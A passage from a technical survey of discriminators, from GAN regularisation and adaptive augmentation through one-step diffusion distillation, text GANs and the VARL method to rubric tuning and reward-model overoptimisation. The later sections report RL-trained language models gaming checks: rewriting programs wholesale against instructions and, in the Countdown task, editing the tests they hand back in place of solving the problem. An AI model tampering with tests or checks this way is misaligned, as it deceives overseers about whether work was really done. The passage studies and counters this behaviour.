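Other researchers are still changing the objective. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) trains the generator to raise the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when separating real images from fakes. The best discriminator for that objective can jump abruptly between 0 and 1, so the method limits its slope, as the Wasserstein GAN does. With identical networks and 20 passes through the data, it reduced FID from WGAN-GP's 60.0 to 44.2 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from 102.5 to 28.4 on pictures of bedrooms. R3GAN reached 1.96 on CIFAR-10 with a larger model and full training. The comparison with WGAN-GP is fair because the conditions match, but scores this high reflect how fast each method improves early in training more than where either would settle.

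## Image discriminators that memorise or forget

Gradient penalties limit how sharply a discriminator's score changes from one image to the next, but what the score measures can still change during training. A discriminator trained on few real images can memorise them and then reject genuine photographs from outside its training set. It can also forget earlier fakes, so the generator can return to images that the discriminator used to reject. Both problems date from the years when GANs led image generation, and similar ones have returned now that developers use discriminators to turn slow diffusion models into single-step generators.

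### Learning the real images by heart

*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) is the standard study of memorisation, and its remedy is now a routine baseline. Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on random subsets of FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs, and always measured FID against the full set. FID fell in the same way at the start of every run and then began to rise. The rise began sooner when there were fewer training photographs.

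The discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlapped at first and then drifted apart, and FID began to worsen at about the point where they stopped overlapping. The discriminator scored photographs held back from training more and more like generated ones. By then it was relying on a handful of features, so the generator could get good scores with images that were otherwise nonsense. Shrinking the discriminator generally made FID worse and didn't stop the memorising.

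*A Comprehensive Survey on Data-Efficient GANs in Image Generation* (2022) gives FID scores for two subset sizes, with and without adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), the remedy that Karras and colleagues proposed.

| Training photographs | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN2 with ADA |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 49.68 | 10.96 |
| 1,000 | 100.16 | 21.29 |

The version with ADA has a reported FID of 4.30 with all 70,000 photographs. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports 5.30 for the same model, only because it used a different method to shrink the photographs, so a one-point difference between two papers may not reflect any difference between the models.

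FID also has a bias that grows as the training set shrinks. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of a hypothetical generator that returns random photographs from its training set. With 1,000 training photographs, ADA's FID only matched that generator's. At that size, FID therefore can't distinguish a generator that has learned to draw faces from one that copies its training photographs.

### Two statistics and a dial

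ADA needs a running measure of how far the discriminator has overfitted. Karras and colleagues tested two, both calculated from raw scores averaged over 256 images:

$$r_v = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{train}}]-\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{held-out}}]}{\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{train}}]-\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{generated}}]}, \qquad r_t = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(s_{\text{train}})]$$

The ratio $r_v$ is the gap between the discriminator's scores for training and held-out photographs, divided by the gap between its scores for training photographs and generated images. It is 0 if the discriminator scores held-out photographs like training photographs, and 1 if it scores them like generated images. The numbers below are invented.

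| Stage | Training photographs | Held-out photographs | Generated images | $r_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.13 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 0.6 | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| Late | 3.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 | 0.83 |

In the last row, the discriminator gives a typical training photograph a 95% probability of being real and a typical held-out photograph 12%. The held-out photographs are also real, so the discriminator would push a generator that produced images exactly like them to change its output.

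Calculating $r_v$ means keeping some photographs out of training, which is a drawback when there are only 1,000. The alternative, $r_t$, needs no held-out photographs. It is the share of training photographs with positive scores minus the share with negative ones, so if 80% are positive, $r_t$ is 0.6, the target Karras and colleagues used. A high $r_t$ is weaker evidence of memorisation than a high $r_v$, because a discriminator can also be confident about real images when the generated ones are bad. Huang and colleagues also mention that when overfitting begins, the steepness of the score at real images diverges from its steepness at generated ones.

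ADA responds by altering images at random before they reach the discriminator. It applies 12 kinds of change, such as flips, rotations, shifts and colour changes, each with probability $p$. At $p=0.2$, only about 7% of images receive none of the 12, so the discriminator rarely gets the same version of a photograph twice. Training starts with $p=0$. After every 256 images, $p$ goes up by a small fixed amount if $r_t$ is above the target and down if it is below. Karras and colleagues suggest letting $p$ climb from 0 to 1 over 500,000 images, which makes each adjustment about 0.0005.

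The generated images go through the same alterations as the photographs, including when the generator trains. If the discriminator trained on rotated photographs and unaltered generated images, the generator would start drawing sideways faces.

Even when both the real and generated images are altered, sideways faces can leak into the generator's output if every image is rotated. Suppose the rotation is chosen at random from 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If it is applied to every image, a quarter of the faces end up in each position, whichever way up the generator draws them, so the discriminator cannot detect the error. If it is applied with probability $p=0.8$, upright photographs stay upright 40% of the time and end up in each of the other positions 20% of the time. A generator that draws sideways faces produces a different mixture, which the discriminator can detect. In tests with real networks,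 leaks were unlikely as long as $p$ stayed below 0.8.

ADA has limits with both small and large datasets. With 2,000 photographs, $p$ rose past the safe limit, and FID had already begun to worsen when $p$ was about 0.5. With 140,000 images (the full set plus mirror images), every kind of alteration did harm. Gains elsewhere were large. On 1,336 faces from artworks in the Metropolitan Museum, for example, ADA cut FID from 57.26 to 18.22.

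*StyleGAN-Human* (2022) found a similar boundary for full-body images of people: ADA helped when the training set had fewer than 40,000 images. Adding 10,000 photographs to the study's smallest training set lowered FID by about 40%. Karras and colleagues themselves advise collecting more real data first and using augmentation to fill the gaps.

### Forgetting earlier fakes

The real images stay the same throughout training, but the generated ones keep changing, and the discriminator normally trains only on the latest. Neural networks that learn a series of tasks tend to forget the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 2018 two groups argued that a GAN's discriminator also learns a series of tasks, because each new version of the generator creates a new one.

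Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, trained a GAN on points in eight clusters around a circle. A good generator would cover all eight, but theirs put nearly all its points in one small region. The discriminator learned to give higher scores to points further from that region, whether or not there was real data there. When the generator moved, the discriminator began to penalise the new region, and scores in the old one rose again. By update 3,500 the discriminator classed the fakes from update 3,000 as real. Because the discriminator kept forgetting in this way, the generator went round the circle indefinitely.

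Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, observed the same cycle, in which the generator eventually returned to the cluster where it had started. On handwritten digits, Thanh-Tung and Tran tracked the discriminator's scores for a fixed set of fakes from update 10,000 to 200,000. Each fake's score varied at random without a gradient penalty, but a discriminator trained with one consistently scored the old fakes below 0.5.

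Thanh-Tung and Tran also returned to the two-number game, in which the real data is a single point at 0, and replaced the discriminator's single slope with a small neural network. They proved that when the current fake is at 1, the best discriminator for telling 0 from 1 has a score that always decreases from left to right. A fake at −1 therefore scores higher than the real data, even if the generator recently produced fakes there and the discriminator had learned to reject them. The generator moves left and overshoots 0, as in the original game.

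When they added one old fake to its training data, the discriminator had to score the real data, located at 0, higher than points on both sides. Its score then peaked at the real data, and the generator settled there apart from small fluctuations, which they attributed to the large learning rate.

One remedy for forgetting in image discriminators is a replay buffer, a store of the generator's earlier output. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) describes one for a model that makes synthetic pictures of eyes look realistic. Half of each batch of fakes comes from the current model and half from the buffer, and after each update new images replace a random part of the buffer. The paper introduced the buffer because training could diverge and because the model kept reintroducing flaws that the discriminator had forgotten.

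The buffer has to be large enough to keep old images until the discriminator would otherwise forget them. If it holds 1,000 images and each update replaces 32, an image stays for about 31 updates on average. It would hold almost nothing from 500 updates earlier, which was long enough for the discriminator in the eight-cluster experiment to forget. Thanh-Tung and Tran also argue that storing old fakes is inefficient for images, because the number of samples needed to represent an old distribution grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

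Liang and colleagues store no images. They estimate which of the discriminator's weights mattered most for rejecting past fakes and penalise changes to those weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i S_i\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\bar\theta_i$ is an average of its past values, and $S_i$ is its estimated importance. Estimates of importance fade over time, because otherwise the penalty could preserve the discriminator's poor early judgements. Liang and colleagues report that the penalty improved generated faces, small photographs and captions.

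Thanh-Tung and Tran tried a simpler method, which counted errors on real images ten times as heavily as errors on fakes so that the discriminator would keep taking account of real images far from the current fakes. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, this raised the Inception Score, for which higher is better, from 2.05 to 3.38 over ten runs, and the spread between runs fell from 0.91 to 0.08. The improvement is real, but the generator was very weak to begin with. Karras and colleagues' StyleGAN2 scored 9.21 on the same data without ADA.

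A discriminator can become more likely to forget as its generator improves. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018) points out that once the fakes match the real images, the discriminator can only guess, and training no longer pushes it to keep useful features. The paper adds a task based on rotated images, which the discriminator can only do if it retains some knowledge of what images contain.

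### One-step generators

A diffusion model needs many passes to make a picture. Developers can train a copy that needs only one, but copies that only imitate the original's output tend to be blurry. Adding a discriminator discourages blur, because it compares the copy's pictures with real photographs, which are sharp.

In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a generator against a discriminator, each with 8 billion parameters. Training collapsed when they started directly from the diffusion model, so they started instead from a one-step copy that produced blurry images. Even then, the discriminator's loss soon fell to nearly zero, and the generator produced plain-coloured images.

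A discriminator can reach that loss by memorising, or because the real and generated images don't overlap, as happened in early GANs. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes an earlier method, DiffusionGAN, that adds the same kind of noise to real and generated images, much as Arjovsky and Bottou had recommended. Lin and colleagues added no noise, to avoid artefacts in the output, and relied on a version of the $R_1$ penalty.

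The exact $R_1$ penalty was impractical because the software for training models of this size couldn't calculate the second-order gradients it needs. Instead, they added slight noise to each real image and penalised the squared change in the discriminator's score. If the noise has a small variance $v$, the average penalty is roughly $v\,\|\nabla_x s(x)\|^2$, which is $R_1$ up to a constant. This kept the loss above zero and training stable, though only for a while. They used the image generator from after 350 updates because its quality was about to decline.

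In *NitroFusion*, Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent overfitting by replacing parts of the discriminator throughout training. Their discriminator has a frozen network that extracts features from images, with a pool of 480 small scoring networks, or heads, on top. Each update uses a random selection of heads and then resets about 1% of the pool, or roughly five heads, to random weights. A head therefore lasts about 100 updates on average, which leaves it little time to memorise anything. Resetting a head also erases what it had learned about earlier fakes, so the method depends on the other 99% of heads to prevent forgetting.

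The most detailed diagnosis of late decline comes from *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026), which trained one-step generators with a discriminator that also reads a frozen network's features. Following an older design, the discriminator combines these features using random weights, which stay fixed for the whole run and are meant to keep it from relying on a few dominant features. Training improved quickly, then FID began to oscillate and slowly got worse. That looks like memorisation, but ADA made little difference, although it had almost completely prevented a similar pattern of early improvement and later decline when Karras and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GAN on a small data set.

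Li and colleagues suspected that the fixed random combination was at fault. At six stages of training between 5,000 and 30,000 steps, the discriminator scored real images about 5 points higher than fakes. When they swapped in a new random combination, the gap fell to about zero. This test proves little, since any scoring network would probably fail if its inputs suddenly changed.

Their other test is more convincing. They trained a new, simple classifier on the features from each combination. From step 2,500 onwards, these classifiers separated real from generated images less well under the original combination than under a new one. The generator had apparently removed the differences that the discriminator could easily detect and left others in place. For example, if a combination happened to pass on errors in skin texture at full strength and errors in hands at a twentieth of that, the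 generator would get almost no correction for hands until the combination changed.

The remedy is to draw a new random combination every 5,000 steps while keeping the generator, the scoring heads and the optimiser's state. FID improved after the changes, without the late decline. Li and colleagues also altered the $R_1$ penalty, because their discriminator returns many scores per image and the usual method penalises only the slope of the average score. If two scores have slopes of 10 and −10, the slopes average to zero, so there is no penalty. Their version penalises each slope separately.

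With both changes, the one-step version of SDXL, a widely used image generator, reached an FID of 11.03, better than the multi-step original. An earlier version with the same scoring heads but a fixed combination and the usual penalty scored 14.54. Because both parts changed, we can't tell from the difference how much each contributed.

FID may also miss faults that people notice. Lin and colleagues found it less accurate than human ratings. They asked raters to compare each one-step model with its 25-step original. A score of 0 means raters had no overall preference, and 100% means they always preferred the one-step model. Lin and colleagues' image generator scored +37.2% for visual fidelity but −13.1% for structural correctness, such as whether bodies and objects were properly formed, and −8.1% for matching the prompt. Their one-step video generator scored +10.4% for fidelity and −38.5%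 for structure. In the same study, Chen and colleagues' photorealistic model scored below its original on all three criteria, including −21.6% for fidelity.

Lin and colleagues attribute the gain in fidelity to training on real photographs, which corrected the overexposed look of the original model. They suspect the structural errors arise because a one-step network is too limited to switch sharply between different kinds of image. If so, the generator might be unable to fix these errors even if a better discriminator detected more of them.

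## Discriminators trained on human stories and bug fixes

Discriminators have worked less well for text than for images. From 2016 researchers tried to train language models as GANs, but a later comparison found that ordinary language models did better. In 2026 discriminators returned in a smaller role. The generator is now a language model that already writes fluently, a separate check decides whether its output is acceptable, and the discriminator pushes acceptable outputs to be more like what people write.

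### Why early text GANs lost to ordinary language models

An ordinary language model learns by predicting each word of a human text from the real words before it, a method called maximum likelihood training. When the model writes, it continues from its own words instead, and an early mistake can lead it into passages unlike anything it saw in training. These errors accumulate in longer texts. In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) hoped a discriminator would help, because it judges whole passages that the generator wrote.

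A word can't change slightly as a pixel can, so the discriminator's gradient can't guide the generator. A discriminator trained on finished passages also can't reliably score half a sentence.

Yu and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's probability that a passage is human as the reward. To value a single word in the middle of a passage, the generator finishes the passage $N$ times from that point and averages the discriminator's scores:

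$$Q(y_{1:t-1},\,y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(y^{(n)}_{1:T}\big)$$

Here $y_{1:t-1}$ stands for the words so far, $y_t$ for the next word, and $y^{(n)}_{1:T}$ for one of the finished passages, each $T$ words long. Suppose a story begins "The boat" and the generator might continue with "creaked" or "regretted". If four endings after "creaked" score 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the word's score is their average, 0.3. If the endings after "regretted" average 0.05, training makes "creaked" more probable. The method takes a lot of computation because, with 16 endings per word, a 20-word line requires 304 extra passages and a 500-word story requires nearly 8,000.

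The reward also stops working when the discriminator detects generated samples too easily. Reinforcement learning needs some samples to score higher than others, and if every sample scores about 0.001, the generator has almost nothing to learn from. Yu and colleagues therefore trained the generator as an ordinary language model first, so that it didn't start out writing gibberish. They then retrained the discriminator at intervals as the generator changed, using equal numbers of human and generated passages. They reported clear gains over maximum likelihood training on synthetic sequences, poems, speeches and music.

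*Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) measured quality and diversity together and found that maximum likelihood models offered a better trade-off than text GANs on every metric it studied. The paper compared the models across a range of temperatures. Temperature is a setting that changes how often a language model picks its less likely words. If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the text gets safer and more repetitive. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the text gets more varied and clumsier. Because one model can produce such a range of results, a GAN with a higher quality score may just be producing more repetitive text. The paper therefore compared the curves each model produced as the temperature varied.

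*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) considerably narrowed the gap between GANs and maximum likelihood models, but without a clear win. Its ScratchGAN was slightly more consistent than a maximum likelihood model across a whole passage and less consistent from phrase to phrase. On the overall trade-off, one measure put the GAN slightly ahead, while another suggested that the maximum likelihood samples were more diverse.

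### A check multiplied by a discriminator

Reinforcement learning now works well where a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code. But a model trained only on the check (the usual abbreviation is RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) will pass it in any way it can. To fix one wrong symbol, it may rewrite a programmer's whole function. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, added a discriminator that trains alongside the generator and learns to separate its outputs from a set of examples, usually by people. They call the method VARL, and its reward is a product:

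$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

The first factor is 1 if output $y$ passes and 0 if it fails. $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the output came from the examples, $x$ is the prompt, and $\phi$ picks out the part of the output that the discriminator reads. The generator writes eight outputs for each prompt, and training reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. Only finished outputs get a reward, so training doesn't need to try out endings word by word.

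The reason for multiplying is clearest when the generator can cheat the check. Suppose the discriminator gives an honest output 0.5 and a cheat 0.02, and the generator solves only 20% of problems honestly. Adding the two factors would give an honest attempt an average reward of 0.7 and a cheat 1.02, so training would favor cheating. Multiplying them gives the honest attempt 0.1 and the cheat 0.02. Damani and colleagues tested both versions. Adding worked about as well as multiplying for bug fixes, where the discriminator's score rises smoothly as an edit gets smaller, but much worse on a task where the model could tamper with the checker.

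Multiplying also avoids having to choose a weight for style against correctness, although the formula still implies one. The best possible discriminator scores a feature by the same ratio as in an image GAN. If $\rho(z)$ is how often feature $z$ appears in the examples and $\pi(z)$ how often it appears in the generator's passing outputs, then $D^*(z)=\rho(z)/(\rho(z)+\pi(z))$, and the average reward is

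$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \alpha\left(\frac12-\frac14\sum_z\frac{(\rho(z)-\pi(z))^2}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of outputs that pass. The bracket is largest, at one half, when the generator matches the examples exactly. Suppose 10% of human stories are ominous but half of the generator's are. An ominous story then scores 0.17 and any other story 0.64, so a habit that becomes too common lowers its own reward. This works directly against mode collapse. But the bracket as a whole falls only from 0.50 to 0.40, so the generator would still come out ahead if the ominous habit raised its pass rate from 20% to 25%.

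Damani and colleagues use the discriminator's probability directly as the reward, and their appendix derives the problems that three other transformations would cause. The table gives the reward for a passing output at three values of $D$.

| Reward | D = 0.01 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.999 | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | −4.60 | 0 | 6.91 | Average is never positive; no limit in either direction |
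| $\log\big(1+\frac{D}{1-D}\big)$ | 0.01 | 0.69 | 6.91 | No upper limit |
| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | 0.10 | 1.00 | 31.6 | No upper limit |
| $D$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.999 | None of these |

The first transformation makes the bracket equal to minus the KL divergence between generator and examples, so the bracket is never positive. If the divergence is 0.5, raising the pass rate from 20% to 60% lowers the average reward from −0.1 to −0.3, so the generator would do better by failing the check. The next two transformations avoid this, but a single output that the discriminator scores very highly can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones, which makes training noisy. These results are theoretical, and all the experiments used $D$.

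### What the discriminator reads

A discriminator that reads raw text can use any statistical difference between human and generated text, however superficial. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator full stories, it relied heavily on length. The length of the generated stories then swung widely during training, and the stories passed the check less often. A discriminator that penalises long stories drives the generator to write short ones, and the discriminator then has to learn to penalise short stories instead, much like the spiral in the two-number GAN.

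The main method therefore puts another model between the story and the discriminator. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reads every story, human or generated, and describes its plot and structure, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality, in at most three sentences each. The discriminator sees only this description. Training was steadier and the rewards were higher, but the discriminator can't penalise what the description leaves out, such as a pet phrase that turns up in every story. The description also includes opinions, such as whether the story is clichéd, so the discriminator learns partly from another LLM's judgement. For code, $\phi$ only strips out the model's reasoning.

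### Keeping the discriminator in balance

Damani and colleagues used several safeguards against failures known from image GANs. Only the discriminator trains for the first 20 steps, so that the generator doesn't start by optimizing for an untrained critic's scores. After that, the discriminator trains only when its accuracy on the generator's latest batch falls below 80%, which keeps it from becoming so much stronger than the generator that every output scores near zero.

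The discriminator trains on batches with equal numbers of examples and generated outputs. Each prompt comes with one example and eight generated outputs, and training uses one of the eight at random. If it used all eight, the discriminator could reach 89% accuracy by labeling everything as generated. Training also uses only generated outputs that passed the check. Failed outputs get no reward whatever their style, and a discriminator trained on them could rely on spotting obvious errors, which the check already does.

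To prevent cycling and forgetting, half of the generated outputs in each batch come from a store of the latest passing ones, and the other half from a store that keeps a roughly even random sample of everything that has passed since training began. Outputs from the first quarter of training therefore still make up about a quarter of the second store at the end.

Damani and colleagues tested variations of the reward formula, the text the discriminator reads and the KL penalty. They did not test the safeguards one by one, so we don't know which of them matter. They say careful engineering reduced training instability but did not eliminate it.

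### Three experiments

| | Bug fixes | Stories | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the examples | Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the examples |
| Training / test prompts | 22,000 / 500 | 25,000 / 200 | 15,000 / 800 |
| Examples to imitate | Programmers' own fixes | High-scoring Reddit stories | Solutions by o4-mini, another language model |
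| Check during training | The program passes its tests | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite prefers it to the human story | The solution passes the tests that the model hands back |

**Bug fixes.** The buggy programs came from programming competitions. VARL raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 50% to 65%, and it changed about as many words and symbols as the human fixes did. RLVR reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the code from scratch, against the prompt's instructions. With 500 test programs, a 15-point gain is well outside sampling error, though some of the programs attempt the same problem, so they aren't fully independent.

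Fine-tuning on the human fixes gave small edits and little gain in accuracy, and so did training on the discriminator's score without the tests. Damani and colleagues conclude that the size of an edit is easy to learn from examples because it is visible, while correctness is not. One test program used Python's `^` where it needed `**` to raise a number to a power, and sorted a list in a way that left the variable empty. The fine-tuned model corrected the first error and missed the second. RLVR replaced the program with a different, wrong formula. VARL corrected both errors and changed almost nothing else.

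**Stories.** No program can check a story, so this experiment uses a learned critic as the check. For the final evaluation, Damani and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, a stronger judge, and gave it a new prompt that warned against favouring long or ornate stories. VARL's stories beat the human story for the same writing prompt 22% of the time, up from 2%. A generator as good as the Reddit writers would win half the time. RLVR did slightly better than VARL.

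They measured diversity separately, using two statistics. GPT-5.5 labelled 200 stories from each source on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, each with 3 to 10 possible labels. Entropy is high when a model's stories spread evenly across the labels. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share of each label and the human share. For example, if 50% of a model's stories are ominous, compared with 10% of the human ones, and the other tones shrink in proportion, the distance on tone is 0.4.

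RLVR's stories had the lowest entropy and were furthest from the human ones. More than half were ominous, and 30% were overwritten, which almost none of the other methods' stories were. VARL kept most of the human variety. The styles differed on a sample prompt about humans who build their own portal to the world of elves and dwarves. In the fine-tuned model's story, the hero's heart "swelled with joy" three times. RLVR's story ends in a string of one-line paragraphs about light and darkness. In VARL's, a farmer goes looking for his missing brother, and the two end up trading timber with elves.

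No people rated the stories. Changing the judge guards against habits that only Gemini rewards, but not against preferences that LLM judges share. The diversity figures aren't fully independent either, because several of the 15 features, including tone, plot structure and originality, overlap with the description that the discriminator trained on. Damani and colleagues compared VARL with RLVR at three strengths of KL penalty, and even the strongest left the stories further from human ones than VARL did. But they used a temperature of 0.8 in all settings and report no temperature sweep, the test that text GANs failed. A higher temperature would probably make RLVR's stories somewhat more varied, but it seems unlikely to remove so strong a bias towards the ominous.

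In Countdown, a model has to combine three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 2, 29 and 54 and a target of 56, one answer is 54 ÷ 2 + 29. The model receives a blank solution file and a file of tests, and must return both without changing the tests. The proxy score runs the solution against the returned tests, so the model can score well by rewriting them. The gold score uses the original tests.

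The model trained with RLVR soon stopped attempting the arithmetic and edited the tests instead. VARL raised the gold score from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as training directly on the gold score, and only about 1% of its outputs contained cheating. Cheating began to spread around step 30, then fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suspect that once cheating was common in the generator's outputs, the discriminator learned to recognise it as a sign of generated work.

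The scores an ideal discriminator would give support this up to a point. One in ten of the o4-mini examples also cheated, because the researchers wanted imperfect data. If 96% of the generator's passing outputs cheat, an ideal discriminator gives a cheat 0.09 and an honest solution 0.96. But if only 1% cheat, it gives a cheat 0.91 and an honest solution 0.48, which would push the generator back towards cheating about as often as the examples do. The generator stayed near 1%, which suggests the real discriminator was detecting something else, perhaps a difference between the generator's cheats and o4-mini's.

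With a KL penalty, the model trained with RLVR still cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength Damani and colleagues tried. The penalty compares the model with its starting point word by word, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the words of an honest one. The discriminator instead scores the answer as a whole. Damani and colleagues don't claim that VARL will always prevent reward hacking, and it needs examples that mostly show the intended behaviour.

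### Rubrics that stopped separating human from model prose

The story experiment depends on an LLM judge being able to recognise good human writing. Li, Jin and colleagues tested this on academic papers in *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026). They removed one section, such as the introduction, from a well-written paper and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 then compared the original with the replacement, in both orders so that position couldn't decide the result. The judges chose the model's version between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on the pairing of writer and judge.

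The judge did worse when given a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that an LLM wrote for each paper. It then scored the model's section above the human's every time. The criteria listed the claims and results that the section should mention, so a section that summarized the whole paper scored well, and the human section lost points for what its author had deliberately left out. Li and colleagues assume that the human section is better, which is reasonable for carefully chosen papers, but they didn't ask independent readers to confirm it.

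To fix this, they tuned the rubrics on human writing. They wrote a prompt that instructs an LLM to produce a rubric for each paper, and another LLM repeatedly revised that prompt to raise the human section's score relative to the model's. Rubrics from the revised prompt penalise material that belongs elsewhere in the paper, and a single such detail caps a criterion at 5 out of 10. On five papers held back from tuning, the human section went from 4.2 points behind the model's to 2.76 points ahead. The tuned rubrics work much like a discriminator, except that people can read their criteria.

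They then trained a writer, Qwen3.5-27B, on the rubric scores, tuned new rubrics against the trained writer, and trained it again on both sets. They used a third set only for testing. In the scores below, the human section counts as 10.

| Writer | Round 1 rubrics | Round 2 rubrics | Round 3 rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on round 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
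| After training on rounds 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

Training on the first set alone raised the score on that set by 2.9 points but did not raise the score on the third. It lowered the score on the second by 3.4 points, though some of that drop is expected, because Li and colleagues tuned the second set to find fault with the writer trained on the first. The untrained writer also scored above the human author on the second set, but not on the first. Rubrics tuned to the latest writer had stopped penalising an earlier one, as a discriminator does when it forgets old fakes. That is a good reason to keep the old rubrics in training, as Li and colleagues did. They ranked every writer by its worst score across the three sets.

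Li and colleagues ran only one round on novel continuation. The writer's score on the tuned story rubrics rose from 2.8 to 8.2, and the researchers themselves preferred its passages to the untrained model's in 19 of 20 blind comparisons. But its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human passages. The researchers fixed much of this by multiplying the rubric score by the output of a short program that compares 12 measurable features, such as sentence length and punctuation, with those of the human passage. The average sentence fell to about 20 words while the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so it did not reflect the change in sentence length in either direction.

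All of these rubrics stayed fixed while the writer trained. In a short final experiment, also on stories, Li and colleagues trained the writer and the rubric generator together. The writer earned reward for scoring well on the current rubrics, and the rubric generator for rubrics that scored the human passage above the writer's. The score gap between the human and generated passages shrank until the rubrics could no longer separate them.

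The fixed story rubrics, which were not used in this training, suggest that the writer had not matched the human passages as the gap vanished. The writer scored 6.0 on them, against 10 for the human passages, so a rubric could still detect differences that the rubric generator had stopped finding. The gap alone would not have shown this, because it would also vanish if the writer were perfect.

Li and colleagues present the experiment as a positive first result, since 6.0 is well above the untrained model's 2.8. They tested no remedy for the collapse and leave further work for later. Their main recipe, with rubrics fixed in each round, reached 8.2, but the comparison favors it because that writer had trained on the story rubrics used to score it.

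The gap may have closed because a rubric generator is a weak opponent, though the study doesn't establish the cause. VARL's discriminator can learn any pattern in what it reads, and had to be held back at 80% accuracy. A rubric can only use differences that its author can express in a few criteria and that the judge can detect. In the same study, even with well-tuned story rubrics, a weaker judge (Qwen3.5-27B) rated a model's passages 0.55 points above the human ones on average, while stronger judges rated the human passages higher.

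Another option is to train the critic and an opponent against each other, then freeze the critic before training the writer. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did this for Chinese greetings, such as New Year wishes. One model wrote bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad, an LLM judge tried to catch them, and a third model used the judge's mistakes to improve the judge's instructions. The final judge was lenient, accepting 98% of the good greetings and about 27% of the poor ones in a test of 2,000. Half of the test greetings were poor, judged by how often people had clicked on and copied them.

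The discriminator was still good enough to train a generator. Human experts rated 95.0% of the trained generator's greetings for common occasions as excellent, up from 57.6%, and 92.4% of those for less common occasions, up from 53.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning alone had already reached 90.0% and 86.2%, so the discriminator added five or six points. The greetings were far shorter than stories.

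## Training against a judge and checking with a stronger one

Human experts could check the Chinese greetings, which take seconds to read. Following a generator through a whole training run takes far more ratings, because people would have to judge new outputs at dozens of points and start again for every critic under comparison. Researchers usually use a strong model, called the gold judge, instead of human raters. They treat its scores as correct for the experiment and track them while a generator trains on a weaker critic.

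### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. Their gold judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the winner. They trained critics with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then either trained a generator on a critic's scores or used the critic to pick the best of $n$ answers, and scored the results with the gold judge. Since the gold judge had also supplied the labels, any gap between its scores and a critic's was the critic's error, and measuring it took only computing time.

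They set the gold score of the untrained generator to zero and found that two formulas described what happened next:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the new outputs and the original generator's. The constant $\alpha$ sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the gains run out. Both depend on the critic. The table uses the best-of-$n$ formula with the made-up values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

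| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.50 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.40 |

The gold score peaks at $d=5$, where the slope of its curve, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. By $d=10$ it has fallen back to its starting value, and beyond that the selected answers are worse than random ones. The critic's score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to $d$.

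$d$ grows very slowly with $n$. By the KL formula for best-of-$n$ selection, reaching $d=5$ takes about 200 billion answers per prompt, so no practical experiment would reach the decline in this example. For the gold score to peak at 1,000 answers, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.21.

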